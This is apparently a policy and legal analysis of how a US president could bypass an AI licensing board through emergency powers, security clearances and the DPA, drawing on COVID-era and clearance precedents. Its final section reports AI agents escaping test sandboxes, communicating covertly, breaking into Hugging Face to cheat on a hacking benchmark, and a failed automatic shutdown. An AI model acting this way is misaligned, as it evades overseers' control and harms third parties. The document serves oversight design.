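Vaccine developers also strengthened the FDA's position. In September 2020, nine of them jointly pledged not to apply to the FDA until a final-stage trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. An EUA can't force a company to sell anything, so the White House couldn't get a vaccine out early without a manufacturer's cooperation. But the pledge was voluntary, and the companies had a commercial interest in public trust. A company racing its competitors to release a product might not make the same promise.

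The contribution of the FDA's career staff is harder to judge. Woodcock and Marks made the product decisions, and the agency withstood Navarro's campaign. Yet they had authorized two treatments that didn't help hospitalized patients in the later RECOVERY trial. Expert staff can resist pressure and still make mistakes when the law allows them to decide on weak evidence.

The FDA's clearest defeat was over its own legal powers. On 19 August 2020, HHS announced that the FDA would no longer require laboratories to submit tests they had developed, including COVID-19 tests, for review before use. HHS lawyers believed the FDA could not impose this requirement without formal rulemaking, and officials thought it slowed innovation. FDA Commissioner Stephen Hahn disagreed on the law and the medicine. He refused to post the announcement on the FDA's website, so HHS posted it on its own site.

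Hahn described his call with Azar about the tests as tense. Azar has called Hahn's account incorrect and accused him of threatening to resign, which Hahn denies. Azar prevailed, and four weeks later HHS required the secretary's signature on all new rules, including the FDA's.

HHS could do all this because the FDA's powers legally belong to the secretary. It would have had a much harder time overruling a commission that got those powers directly from Congress. Hahn told the subcommittee that Congress should seriously consider making the FDA independent of HHS, though he also warned against "rogue agencies" and wouldn't speculate about whether independence would have improved the 2020 response.

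The administration also controlled much of what the FDA could say publicly. HHS could veto the agency's interviews and press releases, and the White House placed political appointees in the agency's senior staff. One of them, the media chief, advised Hahn to "message positive always" before the plasma press conference. None of the protections for the vaccine decision applied to public statements.

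### The case for flexibility

The vaccine EUA is the best argument for having an emergency standard. The FDA issued it 21 days after Pfizer applied, and full approval followed more than eight months later, on 23 August 2021. At the peak in January 2021, around 3,000 Americans a day were dying of COVID-19. The FDA might have granted full approval sooner if emergency authorization hadn't been available, but even a few months' delay would probably have led to many thousands more deaths.

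White House urgency was sometimes legitimate. Britain authorised Pfizer's vaccine nine days before the United States did, and a president could reasonably ask why. The FDA's two-month rule for safety data also caused some delay. Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine worked, but applied 11 days later, once it had the data the FDA wanted. That short delay was worthwhile because the standard helped people trust a vaccine that hundreds of millions would be asked to take.

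The argument is weaker for the two treatments. Emergency access to hydroxychloroquine might have saved lives if the drug had worked, and the FDA withdrew the EUA fairly quickly once good evidence showed that it didn't. But 59% of one group of 1,376 hospital patients in New York City received the drug in March and April 2020, according to *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19*. Doctors learn much less from treating patients this way than from a randomised trial. Britain put thousands of patients into the RECOVERY trial during the same emergency and had an answer about hydroxychloroquine within months.

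### Closing the emergency route

The COVID-19 EUAs stayed in force long after Congress and President Biden ended the national emergency in April 2023 because they depended on separate declarations by the health secretary.

In August 2025 the FDA revoked the remaining EUAs for COVID-19 vaccines. It fully approved that year's updated vaccines, but only for people 65 and over and younger people with a condition that raised their risk. Pfizer's vaccine for children under five had relied on an EUA, so it was no longer authorized. The FDA approved the 2026 vaccines for similar groups, according to CIDRAP's *FDA approves new COVID vaccines*.

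In June 2026, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. moved to end the declarations that allowed emergency use authorizations for COVID-19 products. According to *HHS Terminates COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorization Declarations* (Rhoades and Valcarcel, 2026), the declarations for medical devices end 180 days after his decision, around the end of December, and those for drugs and biological products end after a year. Kennedy said this would show that emergency powers are "temporary and targeted".

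By mid-2027 the declarations for drugs will have lasted more than seven years. The statute sets no maximum duration and leaves the end date to the secretary, who could have ended the declarations in the middle of the pandemic or kept them in place for another decade. That discretion matters for any emergency standard Congress might give an AI board.

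## Keeping overseers out by denying security clearances

The executive branch chooses who may see classified information. A president can therefore cripple an oversight board that depends on such information by denying its members access, without dismissing any of them or declaring an emergency. In 2020, by contrast, the FDA's scientists could at least read the evidence, because vaccine makers sent them the trial data.

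### Classification, need-to-know and special access

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets three levels of classification. Officials mark information Confidential if its release could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be "exceptionally grave". They may classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that a contractor produces for it. A developer's tests of its own commercial model would therefore normally stay unclassified, unlike the hacking tests that the NSA runs under Trump's June 2026 order.

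To read a classified document, a person must have a clearance, sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know. They have a need to know if an executive-branch official has decided that they need this particular information for authorised government work.

Special access programmes add another barrier. Each programme's managers keep a list of the people they have admitted, and a Top Secret clearance alone doesn't get anyone onto it. Only a few officials, including the Defense and Energy Secretaries and the Attorney General, may create a programme, and only when the threat to the information is exceptional. The government doesn't acknowledge that some of these programmes exist. The Defense Secretary normally reports to Congress on the Pentagon's programmes, but can share details of the most sensitive ones with only the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee.

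The president has final authority over clearances and delegates it to the heads of departments and agencies. Investigators look into an applicant's finances, foreign contacts and criminal record, and security officers then decide whether access is "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". Members of Congress and federal judges see secrets by virtue of their office, but members of a regulatory board need a clearance.

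An agency can suspend someone's access immediately while it investigates a concern, but revoking the clearance normally takes longer. In *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described the intelligence agencies' usual steps: written notice, a right to a lawyer, a chance to respond and an appeal. Defense Department rules add a hearing. But an agency head can skip a step by personally certifying that following that step would reveal classified information. Most of these protections come from executive orders and agency rules, so a president can rewrite them.

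### *Department of the Navy v. Egan*

Thomas Egan was a labourer at a nuclear submarine base in Washington State. He lost his job after the Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal record, and he appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of federal employees. In *Department of Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the board could review whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether it should have granted the clearance. The majority reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance and that granting one means predicting how a person will behave, which outsiders without security expertise can't do well. The three dissenting justices objected that employees could now lose their jobs over false allegations without a hearing.

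*Egan* concerned a personnel board. The D.C. Circuit, which hears many of these disputes, has since applied the ruling's reasoning to courts too. Judges there won't review a security judgement about a particular person, but they will examine the methods an agency used.

| Complaint | Will a court hear it? | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Security officers misjudged the risk | No | *Egan* (1988) |
| The reason for revoking the clearance was unconstitutional | No, unless Congress limits the executive's discretion | *Lee* (2024) |
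| Security officers asked unconstitutional questions | Yes | *Greenberg* (1993) |
| A colleague knowingly gave them false information | Yes, as a discrimination claim | *Rattigan* (2012) |
| The agency skipped its normal procedure | Yes | *Zaid* (2025), which the government appealed |

Clearance delays are also hard to challenge. In April 2026 another appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, rejected a former Homeland Security employee's claim that officials had stalled his clearance in retaliation for a discrimination complaint, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026).

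### Whether Congress could change the rule

In *Egan*, the Supreme Court decided what powers Congress had given the Merit Systems Protection Board, though government lawyers often cite the case as proof that the Constitution gives the president sole control over secrets. According to the transcript of the oral argument, the government called its position "the most plausible reading of the statutory text". The Court wrote that courts hesitate to intrude on national security "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", and *Lee* contains a similar reservation.

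Congress has legislated on clearances several times. In 1994 it required the president to set procedures that give people reasons and a chance to respond before they lose access. In 2004 it set targets for how fast agencies should process applications, and in 2014 it barred agencies from revoking clearances to punish lawful whistleblowing.

The executive's best answer is also in *Egan*, where the majority wrote that the president's authority over such information "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant". The two passages are compatible if Congress can regulate a power that it didn't create. On that reading, Congress could probably entitle an oversight body to certain information and require fair procedures for clearing its staff, but a law that forced the president to give a named person access to secrets would be much harder to defend.

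### The Oppenheimer hearing of 1954

J. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, and until 1952 he chaired the scientific committee that advised the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1949 the committee opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, which made him powerful enemies.

In November 1953 a former congressional aide wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut him off from secrets, and the Atomic Energy Commission suspended his clearance in December. A three-member panel held hearings for about four weeks the following spring. Oppenheimer's lawyers had no clearances, so the commission kept some documents from them. The FBI also listened to his conversations with them.

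The panel found Oppenheimer loyal but voted 2–1 against restoring his access. The commission agreed 4–1 on 29 June 1954, a day before his consulting contract expired. If its only aim had been to protect secrets, the commission could have let the contract lapse. In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

Oppenheimer got far more procedure than most people who lose a clearance, and he still lost his. The Atomic Energy Commission, which decided his case, was also an independent body, so taking clearance decisions away from the president doesn't guarantee that they will be fair.

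### The ethics inquiry of 2006

After the September 11 attacks, President Bush let the NSA intercept some Americans' international communications without warrants. In early 2006 the Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates misconduct by the department's lawyers, opened an inquiry into whether those who approved the programme had acted properly.

The investigators couldn't get clearance to learn about the programme, so the inquiry ended in May before they had interviewed any of those lawyers about it. Marshall Jarrett, who led the office, complained that nobody had stopped one of its investigations in some three decades. He also pointed out that the department had quickly cleared a large team to find out who had told the press about the surveillance. In July Attorney General Alberto Gonzales told senators that Bush himself had decided to refuse the investigators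 clearance.

Bush reversed the denial in November 2007, days after a new attorney general took office, and the inquiry restarted about 18 months after it had closed. Nobody had publicly accused the investigators of being a security risk. The government had a real interest in limiting how many people had access, but it had already granted access to more people when it wanted their work done.

### The revocations of 2025

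Mark Zaid is a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, including the one whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. On 22 March 2025 Trump told every agency to revoke the clearances of Zaid and others on a list of political opponents and former officials, saying their access was "no longer in the national interest". The agencies obeyed without assessing Zaid individually. They also refused to let him see a complaint he had helped a client file.

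On 23 December, Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Zaid and blocked the revocation while the case continued. Ali reasoned that the court could hear the case because Zaid was challenging the lack of any assessment, not the result of one. He found that Trump had probably violated Zaid's rights to free speech and due process. The injunction still allowed agencies to revoke the clearance again through the ordinary process. The government restored Zaid's access in January 2026 and appealed. Foretek (2026) reported in *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid* that the government had left open the possibility of a new revocation for other reasons.

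Trump also issued orders suspending clearances at four large law firms and restricting their access to federal buildings. In *Jenner & Block LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025), a U.S. District Court judge found that Trump had picked the firm because of its clients, its causes and a lawyer who used to work there. Judges struck down all four orders.

The D.C. Circuit heard the government's appeal on 14 May 2026. The firms' lawyer said that Trump had bypassed the 13-step analysis officials normally use (Bloomberg Government, *Trump's Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges*, 2026). The government argued that courts can't review any revocation, even one based on race, religion or a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe (Foretek, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*, 2026). Judge Neomi Rao questioned whether precedent left the court any room to decide the clearance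 dispute (Bloomberg Government, *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*). If courts accepted the government's argument, a president could openly strip a regulator's clearance for voting the wrong way.

In August 2025 the administration revoked the clearances of 37 more current and former national security officials, according to the Associated Press' *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026). A year later the Pentagon announced on social media that it had revoked the clearance of Frank Kendall, a former Air Force Secretary and critic of Trump, accusing him of leaking secrets about the president's new aircraft. Kendall denies it and plans to sue. Zaid, who is his lawyer, told Military Times that the Pentagon hadn't sent the usual statement of reasons or specified what Kendall had disclosed (*Former Air Force secretary to join others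 in lawsuit against White House*, 2026).

### Inspectors general and their statutory access

Inspectors general audit and investigate federal departments from the inside. Unlike the ethics office in 2006, they have a statutory right of access to all of their department's records, under the Inspector General Act. But from 2010 the FBI withheld some records from the Justice Department's inspector general, and in 2015 the Office of Legal Counsel largely agreed that other laws restricted his access. Congress responded in 2016 by amending the Act to give access "notwithstanding any other provision of law", except where a statute expressly names inspectors general.

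Some department heads can also stop an inspector general's investigation. The Defense Secretary may prohibit the Pentagon's inspector general from starting or finishing an investigation that requires sensitive operational plans, intelligence or certain other secrets, if the Secretary finds this necessary for national security. The inspector general must tell Congress within 30 days, and the Secretary then has 30 days to explain. The heads of the Justice, Treasury and Homeland Security departments have similar powers. So do the CIA director and the Director of National Intelligence, who must report their reasons to the intelligence committees within seven days.

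Department heads seem to have used these powers rarely. In January 1998, Attorney General Janet Reno used them for law-enforcement reasons to delay publication of a report on alleged links between the CIA and cocaine dealers. The inspector general released it that July. The duty to notify Congress probably discourages casual use because it puts the dispute on record. But that duty doesn't help an inspector general who has been dismissed, and Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025.

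### The executive's case for control

Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira held clearances when they leaked large numbers of classified documents, Snowden in 2013 and Teixeira in 2022 and 2023. Each additional person who can read classified material could leak it or become a target for foreign spies. A test report explaining how an AI model broke into a power grid's controls could help an attacker almost as much as the model itself.

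Officials often have to decide whom to trust with classified information on incomplete evidence. In its February 2026 appeal in Mark Zaid's case, the Justice Department argued that clearance decisions belong to the executive branch and that judges shouldn't second-guess them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored* (2026). If a court wrongly restores someone's access, it can't undo the disclosure of what that person then reads.

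This is a strong argument for letting security officers judge whether a person is reliable, but a much weaker one for keeping an entire oversight body away from a subject. In *Egan*, the Justice Department's *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* argued that the personnel board's mission was to protect employees, not the nation's security. The government would have a harder time saying something similar about the model board, because Congress would have created it partly to protect the public from dangerous AI.

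### Three ways to shut out the model board

The president could refuse to clear the board's members or revoke their clearances later. If security officers assessed a member individually and found a risk, that member would have almost no case in court under *Egan* and *Lee*. A member who got no assessment could sue as Zaid did, but his injunction took effect 297 days after Trump's memorandum, nearly ten times the board's 30-day review period. A judge could not restore a clearance to a new member who had never held one. The president could also clear only the members he agreed with, leaving the others to vote without the evidence or rely on their colleagues' account of it.

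Clearing the staff slowly would attract less attention than denying clearances. The board's five members can't interpret a complicated hacking test without engineers to help them. The 2004 law set a target of 60 days for most clearance applications, twice the board's review period, and Top Secret cases often take much longer. Since nobody has to be refused, there is no decision to appeal or justify.

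Moving the work into a special access programme would exclude the board most completely. Suppose the Pentagon hires a developer to train a military model above the board's threshold. The licensing law would still apply, but the company's staff could commit a crime by describing the model to anyone the programme's managers hadn't admitted. The managers could say that the board had no need to know. The board's lawyers would have a good argument that Congress created that need by requiring a licence, but the executive branch decides who needs to know, and the board might never hear of the programme.

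The board has more power over ordinary commercial systems because it can inspect companies and ask for their test results. The government can't normally classify those results just because they are alarming, but it could restrict later work by taking over the testing or putting it under a classified contract. The board should therefore get the companies' data early.

### What outsiders could notice

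Outsiders can't read the secret material, but they can sometimes see the effects of keeping it from an overseer. Each of these signs could have an innocent explanation, so several together mean more than one alone:

- Officials skip the usual notice or give a reason other than security. Trump's memorandum on Zaid never mentioned national security.
- People doing work that the administration favours get access quickly while the overseers wait, as the leak investigators did in 2006.
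- A revocation follows a policy dispute, or comes when the person's access was about to end anyway, as Oppenheimer's was.
- The board's staff wait much longer than people in comparable jobs elsewhere. The board could publish the number waiting and the median delay without revealing any secrets.
- Some members repeatedly abstain, or the board's decisions state that it couldn't examine the government's evidence.
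- A developer announces a large classified contract and its computing capacity grows, but it applies for no new licence and its licensed training runs don't account for the extra chips.

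## How a declared emergency could displace an AGI oversight board, step by step

Two scenarios show how a president could combine these laws against the model board. In the first, the board has refused to license a training run that the president wants to go ahead. In the second, the president wants to take offline a system that the board has licensed. A drafter or judge can test any regulator the same way by asking, at each stage, which power the president is using, whether a court would uphold its use, what the company and the regulator would probably do, and who could sue.

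In both scenarios, Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act (DPA) beyond 11 December 2026, and the president has just declared a national emergency over a foreign government's theft of American AI models.

### The board refuses a licence and the president orders the run

A developer applies to train a system above the compute threshold. The board refuses on day 30 because the company can't show that it could contain the system. The president believes that a rival country is about to train a similar system.

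On the first day, the president's best tool is an allocation order under Title I of the DPA, directing the company to train the model. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) doesn't fit a domestic training run. The DPA order wouldn't need the emergency declaration, but the president would probably cite it anyway, as the administration did when it reopened Sable's pipeline (Bloomberg Government, *Trump’s Pipeline Order to Test Limits of Cold War-Era Authority*, 2026). The president can also choose which official signs the order. In September 2026, Trump expanded the Interior Department's DPA authority over energy projects (Fernandez, *Trump expands federal power over energy production as Sable pipeline fight continues*, 2026).

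A California judge found in April that Sable's DPA order didn't conflict with state permit requirements, because the company could obey the order and still get the permits (Hot Air's *California Judge Overrules President Trump on Oil Production* (2026)). To avoid the same result, officials would write an order that sets a fixed hour by which the developer must start and names the licensing law as one it should disregard.

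This order's legality depends on two untested readings of the DPA. The first is that allocating services includes making a company build something new, and the second is that a DPA order overrides a federal licensing law. Judge Wilson's ruling for Sable gives some support to the first, but it concerned an existing pipeline. Another federal judge, Dolly Gee, had dismissed a related Sable lawsuit in July, finding, according to Law360, that the company had shown no existing contracts that would have to give way to prioritised ones. If the Act only reorders work that a company already has, it can hardly compel a new training run.

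On the second reading, the government would borrow Wilson's argument, quoted by Columbia Gorge News, that "de facto vetoes" by states would "neuter the force of the act". The board would reply that Congress created its veto in a later, more specific law. James Coleman, an energy law professor, told Law360 that states would keep their permitting powers under federal statutes such as the Clean Water Act even if Wilson's view prevailed. If he is right, a federal board's licensing power should survive too.

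The company applied for the licence, so it probably wants to train, and it may have asked for the order. Sable restarted its pipeline the day after receiving a Defense Production Act (DPA) order. But a company that requests an order has a weaker claim that the government forced it to act. When Sable argued that the DPA order was an event beyond its control, California's fire marshal rejected the argument, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States of America v. Plains All American Pipeline L.P*. The board could immediately order a pause and publish its reasons for refusing the licence. The pause order wouldn't physically stop the computers, but it would give the company's lawyers a second legal duty to consider.

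In the first week, the dispute would go to court if anyone could sue. The president could dismiss the board's members to keep them from suing. The law on acting officials doesn't cover multi-member boards, so the seats would stay empty until the Senate confirmed replacements.

The training run could finish in the first month. A run at the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order would take about 29 days on a computing cluster at the order's threshold for clusters. Congress's fast-track vote on ending the emergency could take 36 days, and even a successful vote would leave the DPA order in place.

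By the end of the first year, the military might already depend on the system. New board members could license it retroactively, which would probably end any lawsuit. If the government lost, a judge could bar the company from deploying the model and perhaps order it to delete the weights, but section 707 might protect the company from fines.

### The board approves a system and the president shuts it down

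A developer has sold a licensed system to the public for three months. Officials conclude that foreign intelligence officers are using it to plan cyberattacks, and the president wants it offline by midnight.

On the first day, the president could use IEEPA to block service to foreign users. The Commerce Secretary could instead send the company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes an export license requirement and doesn't rely on the emergency. IEEPA gives the stronger authority, despite its exemption for informational materials, but a letter is harder to challenge in court. Neither power clearly covers American users, though they may lose access too, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026.

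The company would almost certainly obey, given the penalties for refusing. Switching a system off breaks none of the board's rules, so the board would have nothing to enforce. Its most useful response might be to open its own review and, if the evidence justified it, order a narrower pause. That would at least put reasons on the public record and create a way to restore the system.

The company could sue in the first week, but it would probably try to negotiate before that because the government is an important customer and can send more letters. The company's other customers could also sue, as Legion LegalTech did 11 days after Anthropic received its letter.

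By the end of the first month, a judge might have let the system return. When the Trump administration cited national security to stop work on offshore wind projects already under construction, five courts issued preliminary injunctions that let work continue, according to The Maritime Executive's *Judge Orders US Defense Department to Resume Review of Wind Energy Projects* (2026). Some judges suggested that the government wasn't making its security claim in good faith (Law360's *Feds' Wind Farm National Security Claim Faces Skepticism*). An AI company would find it harder to win against an export-control letter, because courts review those letters narrowly.

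The president would have to renew the emergency within a year to keep an IEEPA order in force. By then the company might have replaced the system with a newer one. The larger effect would be on other developers, who might start asking the White House for approval before applying to the board.

### Why the order to stop is easier to defend

| | Order to train without a licence | Order to take a licensed system offline |
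|---|---|---|
| Best legal basis | DPA allocation power | IEEPA, for foreign users |
| Must it override the board's statute? | Yes | No |
| Closest recent case | Sable's pipeline, where the order displaced state law | Anthropic's models, where the controls ended before any ruling |
| Main weakness | The DPA has no clause that suspends other federal laws | Authority over American users |
| Company's likely response | Start the run, if it wanted to train | Obey, then negotiate or sue |
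| Clearest plaintiff | Possibly nobody | The company |

The president has a much stronger legal argument for stopping the licensed system than for ordering a company to proceed, but the order to stop is more likely to end up in court because the company loses its product and so has a reason to sue. If a company welcomes an unlawful order to proceed, the people who object may have no right to sue.

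### Who could sue

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. A developer that can no longer sell its system easily meets this test, but the model board might not, because it would be suing its own government.

The model board would first have difficulty finding a lawyer. The Justice Department represents federal agencies in court unless a statute provides otherwise, and the board's statute doesn't. The department is unlikely to challenge a presidential order, and it has switched sides before. In 2020 the United States and California jointly obtained the decree that kept Sable's pipeline shut, but in March 2026 the department asked the court to end the decree. Executive Order 14215, which Trump signed in February 2025, also bars executive officials, including those at independent regulators, from taking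 legal positions on behalf of the United States that contradict the president or attorney general, unless they have permission.

Even with its own lawyers, the board would need a right to sue. The Administrative Procedure Act lets a "person" challenge agency action, but its definition of a person excludes federal agencies. In *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Newport News Shipbuilding* (1995), the Supreme Court held that a Labor Department official couldn't appeal a ruling by the department's review board just because the ruling interfered with the official's work. The Court noted that Congress could grant such a right by statute.

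The best precedent for the board is *United States v. Nixon* (1974), in which a special prosecutor took President Nixon to court over the White House tapes. The Supreme Court heard the case because a Justice Department regulation gave the prosecutor the power to sue and protected his independence. The board could argue that its case is stronger because its powers come from a statute, which outranks a regulation. But the Court relied partly on the prosecutor's protection from dismissal, and the board's members have probably lost theirs since *Slaughter*.

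The board would do better to sue the developer for training without a licence. Regulators can normally sue companies that break their rules, so standing would be much less of a problem. The board would still need a lawyer willing to file the case.

Others could try to sue over the order to proceed:

- A rival developer could claim lost business, which courts accept as an injury when the government unlawfully helps a competitor. It might prefer to ask for a DPA order of its own.
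- A state could sue if the order overrode its own AI laws. California had that kind of interest in the pipeline case, where it alleged violations of the Administrative Procedure Act, the separation of powers and the Tenth Amendment.
- A public interest group would have to show that harm was "certainly impending", the test in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). That is difficult when the harm is a possible loss of control over an AI system.
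- Individual members of Congress usually lack standing. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse instead offered a supporting brief in the pipeline case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. Wright*.

### Restraining orders, injunctions and stays

The fastest remedy is a temporary restraining order, which a judge can issue within hours and, in rare cases, before hearing from the other side. It normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. A preliminary injunction takes longer to get and can last until the end of the case. In deciding whether to grant either order, the judge considers whether the plaintiff will probably win, whether the plaintiff would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, and how the order would affect the other side and the public.

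A restraining order in the first week might be the only remedy that arrives in time to affect the training run. California asked for emergency enforcement of the consent decree three days after Sable received its DPA order, and Judge Wilson refused a week later. The state moved for a preliminary injunction against the DPA order on 1 May. Wilson held a hearing in June, asked for more briefs and denied the motion on 19 August.

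A plaintiff who wins can quickly lose the benefit of the ruling, because the government can ask for a stay pending appeal, which suspends the ruling while a higher court reviews it. Appeals courts granted stays within a day in both the tariff and steel cases, but they sometimes refuse. In September 2026 the First Circuit declined to suspend an order that blocked changes to mail voting, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Another Win* (2026).

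A stay would keep a licensed system offline, and the company could switch it back on if it won the case. But if a judge had halted an unlicensed training run halfway through, a two-week stay could be long enough for the run to finish.

### How far judges defer on security

Courts defer most to the government on factual judgements about security. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), senior Navy officers testified that limits on sonar training would weaken their forces. The Supreme Court deferred to them and lifted the limits, even assuming that the training harmed whales.

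Judges defer much less to the government on what a statute allows. In October 2026 a divided Ninth Circuit panel upheld an injunction against Trump's 2025 deployment of the National Guard in Los Angeles, finding that he lacked the authority to order it (Law360's *9th Circ. Blocks Trump's Calif. National Guard Deployment*). Patrick Jacobi, a former Justice Department lawyer, told Law360 that the government's reading of the DPA deserves no deference since *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told courts to interpret statutes for themselves.

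This difference helps the president more with the order to stop, because a dispute over that order would mostly concern how dangerous the system was. A dispute over the unlicensed run would mostly concern the meaning of two statutes. The president could also narrow judicial review by signing an order personally. As the Office of Legal Counsel notes, the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't apply to the president, though courts can still review whether a presidential order is constitutional.

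### How far AI could advance during a lawsuit

The tariff litigation gives a rough idea of the delay. The Supreme Court ruled 324 days after Trump announced his "reciprocal" tariffs in April 2025. It had taken *Learning Resources* before the appeals court in that case ruled, according to the syllabus reproduced in Pierre Legrand's *The IEEPA Tariffs Decision in the US Supreme Court*. A dispute that went through every stage could therefore take longer.

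METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. In November 2026 METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace:

324 days ≈ 10.7 months

10.7 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 3 doublings

2^3 = 8

By the time of the judgment, the best models could therefore complete tasks about eight times as long as when the order took effect. Other cases took less time:

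| Dispute | Period measured | Days | Growth at METR's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure | Truman's order to the Supreme Court's ruling | 55 | 1.4 times |
| Pentagon's halt to wind project reviews | Lawsuit to injunction | 67 | 1.5 times |
| Sable's pipeline | Injunction motion to denial | 110 | 2 times |
| Tariffs | Announcement to the Supreme Court's ruling | 324 | 8 times |

The eightfold figure is based mostly on software tasks, so it doesn't imply that models would become eight times as capable at everything, or eight times as dangerous. The estimated pace also depends on which tasks METR includes. When METR revised the set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). At 89 days, growth over the course of the same lawsuit would be about twelvefold.

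Progress could also slow. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, predicted that a slower pace would return in 2026 or 2027 and estimated that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024. At that rate, they would grow by a factor of about 2.7 in 324 days.

The trend describes the best models in the industry, but a system that the president had taken offline would stay the same while competitors improved theirs. Winning the case might therefore restore a product that few customers still wanted. If the president had instead ordered the company to proceed, the judge might be ruling on an old model whose successors the company had already trained.

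### Where displacement would show and what could be undone

| Point in the process | What outsiders could see | What someone could still reverse |
|---|---|---|
| The president declares an emergency | A published proclamation | The president or Congress can end it, but DPA orders and export letters can continue |
| An official sends the company an order | Perhaps nothing, if the company stays silent | A court can suspend it before the company acts |
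| Unlicensed training starts | The board could find it by inspection | The company can stop the run, losing mainly time and money |
| Training ends | An announcement, or nothing if the work is secret | A court can order the company to delete the weights, but can't make its staff forget what they learned |
| The military starts using the system | Possibly nothing | Officials can withdraw it, with more difficulty once operations depend on it |
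| Copies of the weights leave the company | Publication is obvious, while theft may go unnoticed | Almost nothing |
| A licensed system goes offline | Users notice within hours | The company can restore the service quickly, but may not win back its customers |

The best time to intervene in an unlicensed run is between the order and the end of training, a period that may last less than a month. The board could act in that time only if it knew about the order. Energy Secretary Wright announced his order to Sable publicly, but an administration that expected a legal challenge might send the next one privately.

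## Whether a fast AI crisis justifies acting without the board

A president who acted without the board would probably say there was no time to do anything else. That defence has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some AI crises unfold in hours.
2. The board cannot act in that time.
3. The executive can, and it knows enough to act well.
4. The action will be temporary.
5. So the president may bypass the board.

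The conclusion depends on all four premises being true of the same crisis. Each is true of some crises, but a crisis in which all four are true is much harder to find.

### How fast the July 2026 incident moved

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of very hard hacking problems. It had reduced the models' safeguards and put the models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for information that would help them cheat on the test. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers consider this the first real-world case of the loss of control researchers had long feared.

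The worst of the Hugging Face incident took about three days. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents (models that work through long tasks on their own) found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, ran commands on its servers on 11 July, and had administrator-level access to several of its computing clusters by 12 July. METR and the research group Redwood Research, which studied the incident at OpenAI's request, found that about 700 agents took part. Hundreds of them were using one method of entry within hours of its discovery, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). A 30-day licence review is too slow to stop something like this, so the first premise holds.

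But the warning signs began two months earlier. On 12 May, one agent left a note for others in a place where agents weren't supposed to communicate, and on 26 May another reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't understand its significance, and testing resumed. If a board had heard about the May behaviour, it would have had about six weeks to investigate before the break-in.

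### Which step took the time

At first, OpenAI did not know that its models were attacking anyone. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data. An OpenAI security alert went off on 19 July, staff linked the attack to the company's models on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity on its own systems by the time the two companies' security teams spoke. Until 20 July, neither a president nor a board would have known which company to send an order to.

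In a second escape, on 20 September, a research model found a way to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

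In November OpenAI described a new central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a maximum delay of 35 seconds between a decision to intervene and the end of the model's output.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| July: first commands on Hugging Face's servers to OpenAI's alert | 8 days |
| September: escape to alert | Up to 15 minutes |
| September: alert to human acknowledgement | 3 minutes |
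| September: acknowledgement to the end of the run | About 2.5 hours |
| With Control Room: decision to the end of model output | Up to 35 seconds |
| June: Amazon's warning about Fable 5 to the shutdown the government forced | About a day |

In July the main delay was in noticing the problem, and in September it was a broken switch. Both problems were inside the company, and an order from Washington would not have fixed either. The 35 seconds start only when someone decides to intervene. In July, eight days passed before OpenAI's alert, so a faster switch would have made little difference without better monitoring. The switch also cannot retrieve stolen data or turn off a copy of a model running on somebody else's computers.

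Government orders matter more when a company knows about a danger and refuses to stop, which may happen for commercial reasons. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act is one response to that possibility. The order then has to come from outside the company, but either the board or the president could give it, and the same engineers would carry it out at the same speed.

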